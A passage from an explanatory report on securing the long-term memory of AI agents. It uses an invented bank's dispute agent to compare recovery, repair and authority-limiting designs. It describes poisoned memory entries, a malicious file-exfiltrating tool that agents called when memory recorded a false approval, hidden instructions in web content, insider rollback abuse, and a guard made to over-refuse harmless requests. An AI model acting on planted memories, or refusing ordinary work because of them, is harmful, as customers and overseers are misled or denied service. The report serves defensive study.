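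Software can also remove entries without consulting the agent. Besides the approval procedure described earlier, memorywire has a recovery command, which Munirathinam evaluated on a companion benchmark called PurgeBench. The benchmark plants 30 harmful entries of five kinds in a memory, applies a recovery method and scores the result:

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

*ER* measures how much of the harmful content the method eradicated, *UR* how much useful memory it kept, and *RR* how well the memory resists the harmful content coming back. All three run from 0 to 1. A method scores zero if it does nothing, because *ER* is then zero, or if it wipes the memory, because *UR* is then zero. A method that removed all the harmful content, kept 90% of the useful memory and had an *RR* of 0.75 would score 0.71.

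The best of seven methods, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. A method that scanned entries for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, because the planted entries were mostly plausible falsehoods. The false hotel rule is one too, so such scanners would probably do little to protect the bank. The test was small, and Munirathinam developed both the recovery command and the benchmark, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the gap between the two methods.

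The winning method also benefited from information about which sources to distrust. The bank has no such information, because all its corrections come from people it trusts. Provenance becomes useful once someone suspects a particular reviewer, because the bank can then withdraw everything she wrote. If she wrote 100 of the 2,000 corrections and five of hers are harmful, this also withdraws 95 good ones. Colleagues could check all 100 in about 17 hours and restore the good ones. The recovery command supports this because it can preview what it would remove and its deletions are reversible by default.

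Wiping the memory was the only automatic method that removed what Munirathinam calls entangled entries, which are otherwise legitimate memories from a trusted source that contain a harmful instruction. The recovery command sets these aside for a person to review. A correction that gives the right deadline for furniture and a wrong one for hotels would cause the same problem. The bank can avoid much of this problem by allowing only one rule per correction.

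With snapshots, the bank doesn't have to find the bad entry. The software saves a copy of the whole memory each night, and an administrator restores the copy from before the problem began. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes one such system, ChronoMem, and notes that restoring a whole snapshot doesn't require a record of how entries relate to each other. But restoring a snapshot also discards everything the memory has gained since. If the bank discovers a bad correction 15 days after it went live, restoring the copy from the night before it went live also discards about 200 other corrections, most of them good.

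An append-only log can save those 200, because it records every write, edit, merge and deletion as a new line and never changes an old one. Software can start from the snapshot and replay every later line except the bad one. This works cleanly if no later line depended on the bad one. But a reviewer may have edited the hotel rule on day 5, or the software may have merged it into a broader rule on day 9, and those lines make no sense without the missing one.

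### Repairing what the software derived from it

If the software has used the false hotel rule to derive a rule giving 90 days for all travel bookings, deleting the hotel rule leaves the travel rule in force. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from its old ones over several rounds. Removing only the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more of it, but not all.

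Existing memory products mostly ignore material derived from an entry when that entry is invalidated. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated source entries in six of these products, and between 70% and 94% of the affected material stayed in use.

The MemoRepair method withdraws material first and repairs it later. It relies on a provenance graph, a record of which entries the software used to produce each later one. When an entry turns out to be bad, the software follows the links and takes everything derived from it out of use at once. It then tries to rebuild the withdrawn items from sources that are still valid. A rebuilt item returns to use only if it passes its tests and the software has rebuilt any affected items it depends on.

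Rebuilding costs money, so the software chooses what is worth the effort. Let *w* be the value of repairing an item, *c* its cost, and λ the weight that the operator puts on cost. The software picks the set of items that maximises

Σ (w − λc)

and it can't pick an item without also picking the items that one needs. An expensive item that isn't worth repairing for its own sake may still belong in the set because several valuable ones depend on it.

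On a benchmark of tool use, MemoRepair restored 22% of the repairable items to use after a deletion, and 45% after a correction that supplied a replacement for the bad source. Both results were more than 90% of what exhaustive repair achieved, at 57% to 61% of the cost. On a benchmark of long-running memory tasks, it restored 5% after a deletion and 33% after a correction. A deletion often leaves nothing to rebuild from, so the bank should replace the false 90-day rule with the true 120-day one. The software can then use the true rule to rebuild the travel rule.

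After a MemoRepair withdrawal, no affected item stayed in use, but the design guarantees this only if the provenance graph is complete. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These rates are about what we would expect if each item depended on 19 links that all had to be present (1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is 62%). A correction memory would easily lose links, because people write much of it. If a reviewer reads the false hotel rule and later writes a similar one about car hire, no software records that the second rule came from the first.

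The safest assumption is that anything the writer could see may have influenced what it wrote. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applies this rule to memories that a model writes. Its system, LinEra, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model could see when writing it. Destroying the key of one source makes every memory descended from it unreadable, including copies in old backups.

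LinEra was built for privacy, but its tests also show how much information survives when software deletes only the original. Researchers planted secrets in ten long conversations, told the system to forget them, and then gave an attacker all the stored files and current keys. When each entry had a separate, unconnected key, the attacker still recovered 67 of 71 secrets because the model had copied them into other memories. The attacker recovered none when the system used LinEra.

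This safety can cost a great deal of good memory. Forgetting 1% of the turns in a conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked from four turns at a time. If a memory draws on *f* turns and the system forgets each turn with probability *p*, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of conversation turns are erased, along with every memory that drew on them, about 96% of memories based on four turns survive. Session summaries drew on more than a hundred turns, partly because the model also read earlier summaries. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, the erasure halved the score on questions about the conversations with session summaries, from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, but lowered it only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn windows. Ameur and colleagues could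 restore the answers by having the model rewrite the lost memories from the surviving sources.

The same arithmetic applies to merging corrections. If 2% of the bank's corrections are harmful, a rule derived from five corrections has about a 10% chance of including a harmful one, and a rule derived from a hundred has an 87% chance. The bank should have its software merge corrections a few at a time, even if that produces more rules.

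Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to withdraw less. Their software also follows the links from a faulty entry, but it keeps any affected item that has support from a source outside the affected group. It deletes the faulty entries, sets aside derived memories that contain their false details without other support, and reruns the steps needed for a corrected answer.

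They tested this on 150 invented cases of shopping, travel booking and customer support. The faulty memories were planted, out of date, about the wrong user, or garbled by summarising, and the researchers told each method which ones were faulty. They checked whether the repaired agent gave the right answer, and whether the error returned when they asked it the last question again in a new session. In the table, the share repaired for good is the share repaired at once minus the repairs that failed this second check.

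| Repair method | Repaired at once | Error returned | Repaired for good | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34% | 43% | 19% | 4 |
| Clear the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 33% | 4 |
| Follow the links, rerun the necessary steps | 85% | 27% | 63% | 6 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77% | 12% | 68% | 10 |
| Follow the links, rerun nearly everything | 84% | 7% | 78% | 24 |

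Wang and colleagues emphasise the 85%, the best immediate result among the methods they compare, achieved with modest compute. The bank should care more about lasting repair, because each correction affects 50 disputes a day. It would make such repairs only a few times a month, so 24 model calls per case is a small number. On a harder set of 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, the version of the method that uses less compute repaired 68% immediately, and the error returned in 6% of those.

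Entries that should have been updated or deleted earlier were the hardest to repair permanently. When the cheaper method repaired one of these entries, the error returned in 78% of cases. The bank's exception for a postal strike that has since ended is an example of such an entry.

The experiment offers little evidence about derived memories. The software examined 143 of them, found outside support for 141, and set none aside. Its test is lenient because one unaffected source is enough, even if that source supports only part of a memory. The bank's rule about travel bookings would pass if it also drew on one sound correction about flights, even though its 90-day limit came from the false hotel rule.

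Rebuilding a derived rule can fail even when the software correctly identifies what to rebuild. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure the two steps separately. If a memory misses a share *m* of the changes that affect its entries, gets a share *r* of its rebuilt entries right, and happens to be right about a share *a* of the rest, then its overall accuracy on changed entries is

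(1 − m)r + ma

The study tested entries that an assistant had to work out from a person's own rule, such as a list of "important contacts" based on how often the person met them. After the rule changed, a memory system that never detected the change got 7.5% of the affected entries right, while one that detected nearly every change and had its model rebuild the entries got 6.7%. None of the four open-weight models tested rebuilt more than 25% of such entries correctly, while exact calculation got at least 91% right. A stronger Claude model came close to exact calculation when it could see all the relevant records. A good model might therefore rebuild the bank's travel rule correctly, but a person should approve the new version before the agent uses it.

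The bank could also avoid the problem by storing no derived rules. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) compared repairing a memory with rereading the current documents. Two small models had the task of listing patients' medications from intensive-care records. On short records, every memory design processed at least twice as much text as rereading did, counting set-up, repair and use. On records about as long as a short story, memory processed less text than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but still more than rereading only the documents that the task allowed.

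The dispute agent is in a similar position, because each case matches only a few of the 2,000 corrections, and the agent could read those in their original wording every time. Without derived rules, it would handle fewer of the cases that don't closely resemble any single correction. But deleting a software-readable correction would remove nearly all of its influence on later disputes, leaving only the rules that reviewers had copied from it by hand.

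### Decisions the agent has already made

None of these repairs changes what has already happened to customers. Wang and colleagues state that their method can't undo an irreversible effect outside the agent's own records. If a tool can't be reset, someone has to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one.

If the false hotel rule stays live for 20 days, the agent applies it to about 1,000 disputes. If a tenth of those customers claimed between day 91 and day 120, the agent wrongly refused 100 of them, and at $80 each the bank owes them $8,000. The bank can easily pay that, but finding the 100 customers is harder unless the software recorded which corrections the agent retrieved for each decision. Without that record, the bank has to rerun every hotel dispute from the period, and even then it will miss people who asked the agent about the time limit, were told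 it was 90 days and never filed a claim.

Payments in the other direction are harder to reverse. If a correction lets the agent skip the merchant's reply, the agent may send refunds to people who weren't entitled to them. Restoring the memory doesn't bring the money back, and a customer may have spent it or closed the account. Citibank spent two years in court over money it had sent by mistake, even though the recipients were professional lenders whose names it knew. The bank would probably write off most $80 refunds, because recovering them would cost more than they are worth and would upset customers who had done nothing wrong.

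Compensation can also arrive too late to make someone whole. If a bank refuses a refund that a customer needs for her June rent, then pays it in September with interest and an apology, the refusal may already have led to late fees and a damaged credit record.

Disclosures are worse still, because they can't be undone. If a correction relaxes the identity check that the agent makes before discussing an account, the agent might read a woman's recent purchases to her former husband. The bank can tell her, give her a new card and compensate her, but he will still know where she shops.

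Some newer designs try to delay irreversible actions until the memory behind them has settled. Chu describes MemTX, which treats memory changes as provisional transactions and blocks irreversible actions while a change is still provisional. PlanFence requires an agent's plan to cite the records it used and rechecks the relevant ones before the agent acts outside the system. These designs would help if a colleague withdrew the hotel rule while the agent was halfway through a dispute. They wouldn't help with a rule that everyone still believes, because the check would find the record unchanged. Delaying each refund by a day has the same limitation, since the bank could catch only errors that come to light within that day.

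The value of *u* therefore depends on what the correction does. It might be 0.8 for wrongly refused refunds, if the bank keeps good records, and 0.2 for wrongly paid ones. For disclosures it is close to zero, so removing the correction quickly protects later customers but doesn't help those already harmed. The argument for letting corrections take effect at once and fixing them later is reasonable for a rule about furniture deadlines but very weak for one about identity checks.

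### When restoring an old memory does harm

Restoring an old memory also restores its errors. Grok's failure in July 2025 began when an update restored old instructions, and a bank that restores last month's snapshot could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. The postal-strike exception that a reviewer deleted last week would return, and so would any false deadline that somebody had removed since the snapshot.

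*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes a rule for this. If *M*₀ is the memory at the restore point and *P* is a filter that applies today's deletions and access restrictions, then

restored memory = P(M₀)

The software also leaves the log unchanged, so the record of what happened after the restore point survives. The rule stops old errors from returning, as long as the bank includes removals of harmful corrections among the deletions that *P* enforces. But it would also enforce harmful deletions. If a dishonest colleague deleted the sofa correction last week and the bank restores an older snapshot to recover it, the filter will remove it again. Someone has to review the deletions made since the restore point and decide which to keep, so the log needs to record a reason for each deletion.

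People who order a rollback in haste may also have the wrong cause in mind. Suppose the memory supplier changes how its software matches corrections to cases, and complaints about refused refunds jump on a Monday. An administrator wrongly blames the corrections that went live over the previous fortnight, so she restores a snapshot from before then and discards 200 of them. The refusals continue because the rollback doesn't undo the supplier's change. The bank has also lost the sofa correction, and some people who would have received refunds on Monday morning don't get them that afternoon. The administrator could have avoided this by first testing the restored memory on a few hundred recent disputes, which would have shown her that the refusals continued.

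Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life of stored information, and they also list it as "a fresh attack surface". Rollback would appeal to an insider because a single restore can change hundreds of corrections and looks like maintenance. A reviewer whose false hotel rule was caught in March could get it back by having someone restore a February snapshot to fix an unrelated problem. A colleague could remove a good correction by restoring a snapshot from the day before it went live.

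The approval system described earlier wouldn't necessarily stop this, because every correction in an old snapshot may have two genuine approvals. The bank has to require approval for the restore itself. It should also cancel the approvals of any correction it removes as harmful, so that the text can't return without a new review.

A second approver can't practically review a whole snapshot, though. Checking 200 differences at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, and a bank won't wait that long during an incident. Replaying the log without the bad correction produces a much shorter list of differences, often only the correction itself and a few derived rules. The bank should normally use replay and keep whole snapshots for when the memory is so badly damaged that nobody can list what is wrong with it.

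The tools that remove entries by source need similar care. An administrator who wants to get rid of a strict colleague's corrections could report her as unreliable and withdraw everything she wrote. If the software sets the corrections aside instead of deleting them, her colleagues can review and restore them. Wang and colleagues allow for this by keeping quarantined entries in a separate partition for auditors, where the agent can't retrieve them.

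Permanent erasure removes that safeguard. LinEra makes deleted material permanently unreadable, even to its owner. This is right for a customer who wants the bank to delete her old address. But if it were used on corrections, an insider could destroy a good rule, everything derived from it, and the evidence of what it had said.

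## The case for limiting what a correction can authorise

Supporters of limited authority would stop a correction from authorising a refund, because restoring an old memory doesn't recover money that the agent shouldn't have paid. If the agent needs permission from outside the memory before it pays money, discloses account details or skips a safeguard, the harm from a bad correction has a fixed limit, whether its author was careless or corrupt. The limit holds even if every checker misses the correction and nobody notices the harm for a year.

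The approach treats facts, procedures and permissions differently. A fact describes the world, such as a furniture chain's twelve-week delivery time. A procedure tells the agent how to work, such as looking up the promised delivery date before counting the time limit. A permission lets the agent do something it otherwise couldn't, such as refund a large purchase before the merchant replies. In the strictest version, the memory holds only facts and procedures, and permissions are set in software that reviewers can't edit. An entry's wording also can't give it more authority, so an entry that mentions a manager's approval is evidence only that somebody wrote those words.

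An agent's memory can acquire false permissions even when nobody attacks it. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had language models keep records of permissions that changed over time. In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and an approver later narrows this to lunches. A purchasing record with no authority over permissions then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments, and the model copies that category into the permission. In the worst setting, the memory wrongly showed permission for 45% of the requests the agent should have turned down.

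Agents acted on these false permissions in 99% of trials. When the researchers put the correct record in the memory and changed nothing else, the agents took the action in only one of 390 trials. The agents were following their records faithfully, so a more obedient model wouldn't have helped.

### How models treat a remembered approval

A cautious model might still not rely on an approval in its memory. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested this with three agent programs and three models. Each agent had access to a malicious tool, described as a computer status checker, that sent private files to an attacker. The user asked for a routine status check and never mentioned the tool. Han varied whether the tool's description included a warning to inspect its code before use, and whether the agent's memory recorded that the user had already approved the tool. Each condition had 180 runs.

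| What the agent read | Runs in which it called the malicious tool |
|---|---|
| No warning and no remembered approval | 90.6% |
| Warning only | 9.4% |
| Remembered approval only | 100% |
| Warning and remembered approval | 61.7% |
| Both, plus a note that stored records are unverified | 4.4% |

The remembered approval undid most of the warning's effect, and adding one sentence about unverified records restored that effect. With both the warning and the approval present, agents called the tool in 17% of runs with one model and 90% with another. In a smaller test with 40 runs per condition, the rate of tool calls rose from 7.5% without a remembered approval to 85% with the strongest approval, although the rise wasn't steady for one of the two models.

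The invented bank could copy the easy remedy and add a label telling its agent that corrections never authorise anything. Han describes such labels as a "soft gate" that can't replace permissions enforced by software. If the agent ignored the label in 4.4% of cases, it would still act on a correction's authority in 66 of every 1,500 disputes the correction reached. The bank would also have to remeasure that rate whenever it changed models. In testing, the label also cut the use of a harmless tool from 93% to 52%, though the agents usually found another way to finish the task.

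### Authority that depends on origin

A firmer limit needs software outside the model to decide what each entry may authorise. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose that a claim in a summary should have no more authority than its weakest source:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source), over all sources that support the claim

If the bank's software merged a supervisor's correction with a line from a customer's email, any claim based on both would have only the email's authority. An entry with no label gets the lowest authority. The system then compares the authority with the risk of the action. An outside source is enough for looking something up, but a payment needs a confirmation that the platform itself recorded.

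*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) develops this idea into a design called origin-bound authority. A monitor separate from the model labels each entry when it is added to the memory, based on the channel it came through and never on its wording. Entries from a user or a trusted tool can authorise consequential actions, the agent's own notes can only inform them, and entries from outside documents can't authorise them. If the agent paraphrases a web page, its note keeps the web page's label.

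Information from outside can still lead to an action if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as a company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service. Otherwise the user has to approve the action. That approval works once, for one exact tool, value and amount, so an approval for a $40 refund can't release $400.

Louck checked the design with software that examines every state reachable in a small model of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Defences that judged entries by their wording, or by recorded links to earlier entries, failed because an attacker could get the agent to paraphrase the content and lose the link. With origin labels, none of the 3,270 reachable states contained a forbidden action. Louck extended the result to larger memories with a further machine-checked step and an argument by hand. Both results assume that the monitor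 labels every entry correctly.

In tests with eight language models, unprotected agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised where the content came from. Software that scored content for trustworthiness stopped the direct attacks but none of the disguised ones, while origin-bound authority stopped every attack of both kinds. That result follows almost directly from the design if the labels are right, so the effect on legitimate work is more informative. All legitimate actions with two confirming sources went ahead. When Louck removed the route for confirming outside information, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 96% to 77%.

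The design controls the agent's actions but not its answers. If a planted entry leads the bank's agent to tell a customer that her time to file a claim has run out, the monitor has no payment to block, and she may never file.

### One entry with different permitted uses

*SAFE-Mem* covers answers as well as actions. In this design, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, give every stored claim three labels. The first is its kind, which rises from a description of what somebody said, through a fact about a person, a preference and a rule, to a permission. The others are its authority, meaning the strongest kind its source may establish, and its scope, meaning whom that authority covers. A claim's effective level is the lower of its kind κ and its authority α:

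λ = min(κ, α)

A language model assigns each claim a kind, but the claim's authority comes from the system's record of how the text arrived. A user's own words can establish anything up to a permission for that user. A web page can establish only a description, so a line from one counts as a description even if the model wrongly classes it as a permission. When a request arrives, a model works out what kind of claim the request needs and whom the request concerns, and the software withholds any claim that is too weak or covers the wrong person.

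Suppose Alice's assistant reads a review of password managers with a hidden line that falsely claims her team has approved one of them. The assistant can report the line if she later asks what the review said, but it never sees the line if she asks which product her team should use.

A short proof shows that content from outside documents can't have more authority than a description unless the user endorses it, regardless of what it says or how many copies the attacker plants. The proof assumes that the channel records are accurate and that the attacker can't write to the store directly.

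On a benchmark built by Dash and colleagues, SAFE-Mem cut the share of successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra, and from 49.8% to 6.2% with the older GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.6-terra, it also answered 86% of requests about things the user had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 76% for an agent without defences. Origin-bound authority answered only 9.6%, because most of those things had reached the agent alongside outside content. The comparison is harsh on origin-bound authority, since Louck designed it to block actions, and Li and colleagues used a strict version that also withholds entries from answers. But when they used a version that checked only security-relevant values, 39% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded.

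In another test, attack success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.2% to 19.6% when the agent saw weak entries with a warning marker instead of having them withheld. This supports Han's view that a label the model can read is weaker protection than a limit it can't get around.

Another test is closer to the bank's situation, because several users shared one memory. The agent answered questions about patient records, and a malicious user planted entries that made other people's questions retrieve the wrong patient. The agent drafted a query for the wrong patient in 72% of cases, but SAFE-Mem blocked every such query because the patient's identifier came from another user's entry. Without the scope check, 44% of the attacks succeeded. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed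 2%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used only about thirty questions.

### Giving unvetted entries less weight

In the *Membrane* experiment described earlier, an attacker could write false safety lessons straight into the store, but hardly any extra harmful requests got through. The false entries did much more damage by making the guard too strict. *Membrane* refused 32% of harmless requests at a poisoning rate of 20%, the higher of two rates, compared with 11% when its memory was clean. When the researchers cut the weight of unvetted entries to a tenth, none of the false entries surfaced and the refusal rate returned to 11%.

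The arithmetic explains why this worked so completely. The software ranks each entry by

score = similarity × weight

and similarity runs from 0 to 1. An entry with a weight of 0.1 can't score above 0.1, so any fully weighted entry with a similarity above 0.1 outranks it. In most stores, that keeps the unvetted entry out of sight.

For the bank, this would have nearly the same effect as holding each new correction until somebody approved it. The sofa correction would surface no more often than a false one. The experiment measured how well low weight suppressed false entries, but not how many useful entries it would suppress.

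### A genuine label on a false correction

These defences target text that is presented as having more authority than its source has. A reviewer at the bank does not need to fake her authority, because writing corrections is her job. She enters the false 90-day hotel rule under her own login, through the proper channel. The monitor would label her rule correctly and give it the same authority as a true one.

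Louck's software checks for a second source only when an action depends on untrusted memory. If the bank labelled reviewers as trusted users, the hotel rule would pass without one. Louck also tested attacks in which the attacker controls some of the trusted sources. When two sources had to agree, an attacker with one couldn't get a false value through, but an attacker with two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Two sources in the same administrative domain counted as one, so that attack failed. The bank could reasonably count two supervisors on the same team as one source too. But the test covered trusted sources confirming an outsider's entry, and a trusted reviewer's own entry wouldn't need confirmation.

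SAFE-Mem also fits the bank badly because it gives users authority only over their own affairs, while a reviewer's job is to write rules that apply to other people. Her corrections would affect no customers if the bank kept the scope check as it stands, but extending her authority to all customers would remove the protection that worked in the patient-record test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user's mistaken statement still carries that user's authority.

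Stronger proof of who supplied or approved a value doesn't show that the value is correct. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof-checking program Lean to verify that every value an agent passes to a sensitive tool is one the user typed, or one the user confirmed for that exact tool. The paper says explicitly that trust here refers to provenance and authorisation, not to factual correctness. A reviewer who types "90" therefore satisfies the guarantee even if 90 is wrong.

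Ding and colleagues point out that tying authority to origin assumes the record of origin is trustworthy. Insiders pose a further problem, because a correction can be false even when the record of its origin is accurate. The same trust in verified insiders weakened Roy and Basu's risk score. Cerruti and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem without any insider. After they deleted every permission record that cited a source with no power to grant it, the memory still showed false permission for 5.4% of unauthorised requests. The remaining records cited the right people but had the wrong scope or dates, or missed a later withdrawal.

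### Limits that still bind a reviewer

A limit binds a reviewer only if she can't change it and it applies even when her label is genuine. The bank could restrict each reviewer to one business area, such as travel or furniture. The software would check the area against the merchant's category code, which classifies the seller's business, instead of using the similarity measure. A reviewer in the travel team then couldn't help a friend with a furniture claim. The check would also limit the effect of honest mistakes, such as a furniture rule that unexpectedly matches concert tickets. It wouldn't stop the false hotel rule, because hotels are part of that reviewer's job.

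Fixed ceilings restrict what she can do within her own area. Suppose a correction lets the agent pay refunds before the merchant replies. If it affects *n* disputes a day for *t* days, no refund can exceed *c*, and all such refunds together can't exceed *B* a day, then the most the bank can lose is

L = t × min(n × c, B)

With 50 disputes a day and a $100 limit per refund, the bank could lose $5,000 a day, or $150,000 in thirty days. Capping the daily total at $1,000 cuts that maximum to $30,000. The cap has to cover all corrections together, because a reviewer could otherwise get around it by splitting one change into several. A shared cap would also limit the combined effect of the March, April and May corrections.

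A cap on payments does not protect customers who lose money they are owed. In most of these designs, a blocked action counts as the safe result, but the false hotel rule causes harm by making the agent refuse claims, much as the false entries in Membrane made the guard refuse harmless requests. The bank therefore needs limits on refusals as well as on payments. Its software could store the 120-day limit outside the memory and prevent the agent from rejecting any claim as late before the 120 days have passed.

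Expiry dates limit *t*. Xu and colleagues allow a permission to carry an expiry date and a maximum amount, although their experiments used only a yes-or-no confirmation. An expiry date would have ended the extra month that the bank granted during the postal strike. Applying one to every correction would take a lot of staff time, though. If all 2,000 corrections lapsed after three months, staff would have to renew about 667 a month, which would take 111 hours at ten minutes each. If only the 200 that loosen a safeguard lapsed, renewals would take about 11 hours a month.

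Expiry can also remove good corrections, such as those about Christmas orders, and a dishonest colleague could get rid of one by not renewing it. The bank should have the software notify someone outside the team before a correction expires.

Fresh authorisation is the strongest of these limits, because a person approves the particular refund when the agent is about to pay it. The approval should cover only one payment, as in Louck's design. In PerMIT, the agent can reuse an approved value with the same tool at any time and for any purpose, so approving a customer's account for one refund would also approve it for later ones. As with dual control, the approver should be someone other than the correction's author and should see the customer's evidence.

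### What the agent can no longer learn

Suppose a furniture chain goes bankrupt and stops answering letters. The agent still waits two weeks for the chain's reply before it refunds each customer. A supervisor writes a correction that lets it skip the wait for that chain, and customers get their money sooner. A reviewer then writes a correction that skips the wait for three online shops. Her friends plan to claim that goods from those shops never arrived, and the shops' replies would show that the goods did arrive.

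Both corrections remove the same safeguard, carry a genuine label and stay within their author's business area. To compare the limits, suppose each correction affects 50 disputes a day, worth $80 apiece, and every claim against the three shops is false.

| Limit | Correction for the bankrupt chain | Correction for the three shops |
|---|---|---|
| None | All customers get their money at once | Bank loses $120,000 in thirty days |
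| No correction may skip the wait | All customers wait two weeks | No loss |
| $1,000 a day for all such refunds | About 12 customers a day avoid the wait | Bank loses up to $30,000 in thirty days |
| Correction lapses after 14 days | Customers wait again unless someone renews it | Bank loses $56,000 unless someone renews it |
| Staff approve each refund | Customers get their money once staff approve | Bank loses money only on false claims that staff miss |

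Every limit that reduces the fraud also leaves the bankrupt chain's customers or the staff worse off. If staff had to approve each refund, 1,500 approvals at two minutes each would take 50 hours, while checking the correction itself takes ten minutes. The agent would save little work on these disputes, and staff who approve 50 similar refunds a day may stop reading them.

The bank can sometimes avoid the choice by relying on a fact that somebody else records instead of a permission in the correction. Its software could let the agent skip the wait for any merchant on the official insolvency register. The correction would then only tell the agent to check the register, where it would find the furniture chain but not the three shops. This works like Louck's requirement for a second source, but someone has to foresee the problem and find a reliable record.

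Cerruti and colleagues found a similar drawback when they deleted permissions with doubtful sources. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter removed valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three updates worked better. On average, it cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones, although the model had to read up to three times as much text. Rebuilding corrects errors that the software introduced, but it wouldn't remove a reviewer's false correction, because that is part of the history.

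Scope limits have a less obvious drawback. If each correction is valid only in its own business area, and a merged rule may apply only where all its sources do, the broader rule drawn from the sofa, concert and flight corrections applies nowhere, because their areas don't overlap. The agent couldn't use what it had learned from those corrections to help a customer whose wedding photographer never turned up.

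Nobody seems to have measured how much of the benefit of corrections would remain under such limits. The gains in the simulated bank came from rules that told the agent which action to take, and strict limits would block some of those rules. The bank could start by letting corrections change what the agent looks up and how it explains a decision, and requiring authority from outside the memory for any that skip a safeguard. The sofa correction fits neither group clearly, because it removes no safeguard but moves a time limit and leads directly to refunds. If the bank barred corrections from changing time limits, then until someone changed the software, the agent would keep refusing refunds to customers whose furniture never arrived.

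## Who checks the people who can overrule the controls

A cap on refunds limits the invented bank's reviewers, but the administrator who set it at $1,000 a day can change it to $100,000. The head of the dispute team can't edit the software, but she can tell a checker that a correction has to go live before lunch. Dual control, sampling and rollback have the same weakness, because whoever runs them can usually switch them off.

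### The argument over emergency powers

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the manager on call learns that a correction has relaxed the identity check and the agent is reading account details to the wrong people. If he needs a second approver and she doesn't answer until 9 a.m. on Monday, the correction affects about 115 more disputes, and the bank can't make those details private again. Supporters of emergency powers conclude that somebody must be able to act alone.

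They also want one person to answer for the agent. When three people share a decision, as at Citibank, each can rely on the other two, and at Barings no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson. Their best argument, though, is that without an official emergency override, people under pressure will invent an unofficial one, as the staff of Punjab National Bank did by sharing passwords. An official override at least records who used it and when.

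Opponents reply that a dishonest insider will look for the route with the weakest checks. If two people approve 396 of the month's 400 corrections and the other four go through the emergency route, the bank can report 99% compliance even if every fraudulent correction is among those four. An insider can also describe an ordinary backlog as an emergency. And emergency powers usually go to senior people, whom colleagues are least willing to question.

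AI companies face the same dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risks of new models. It also criticizes Google DeepMind because outsiders cannot tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

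The two sides are partly arguing about different powers. The manager on call needs to be able to stop the agent, whereas leaders who override a safety group usually want to go ahead with something. The bank can let one person stop the agent at night without letting that person loosen the agent's rules.

### What fraud investigators report

The largest collection of evidence on insiders comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A typical correction at the bank would affect about 18,000 disputes in that time.

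| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median months to detection | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 | $6,300 |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 | $20,700 |
| One person, any rank | $55,000 | 12 | $4,600 |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 | $10,400 |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 | $27,000 |

Fraud by owners and executives cost their organisations more than nine times as much as fraud by employees. It lasted almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much per month, so seniority seems to help people both take money and avoid discovery. The gap was wider in banking and financial services, at $1.4 million for owners and executives against $64,000 for employees.

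Groups of three or more took almost six times as much as people acting alone, but catching them took no longer. This is a little surprising, since accomplices should be able to cover for each other. Perhaps they do, but a larger group also has more people who might talk or make a mistake.

ACFE asked investigators to name the main weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of controls in 33% of cases, the override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. They blamed override in 19% or 20% of cases at every rank. The bank therefore can't deal with override by watching only its executives, because a junior administrator or a clerk with a borrowed password can get around a control too.

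Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%. Automated transaction monitoring first detected only 3% of the cases, although the frauds it found had lasted a median of 7 months.

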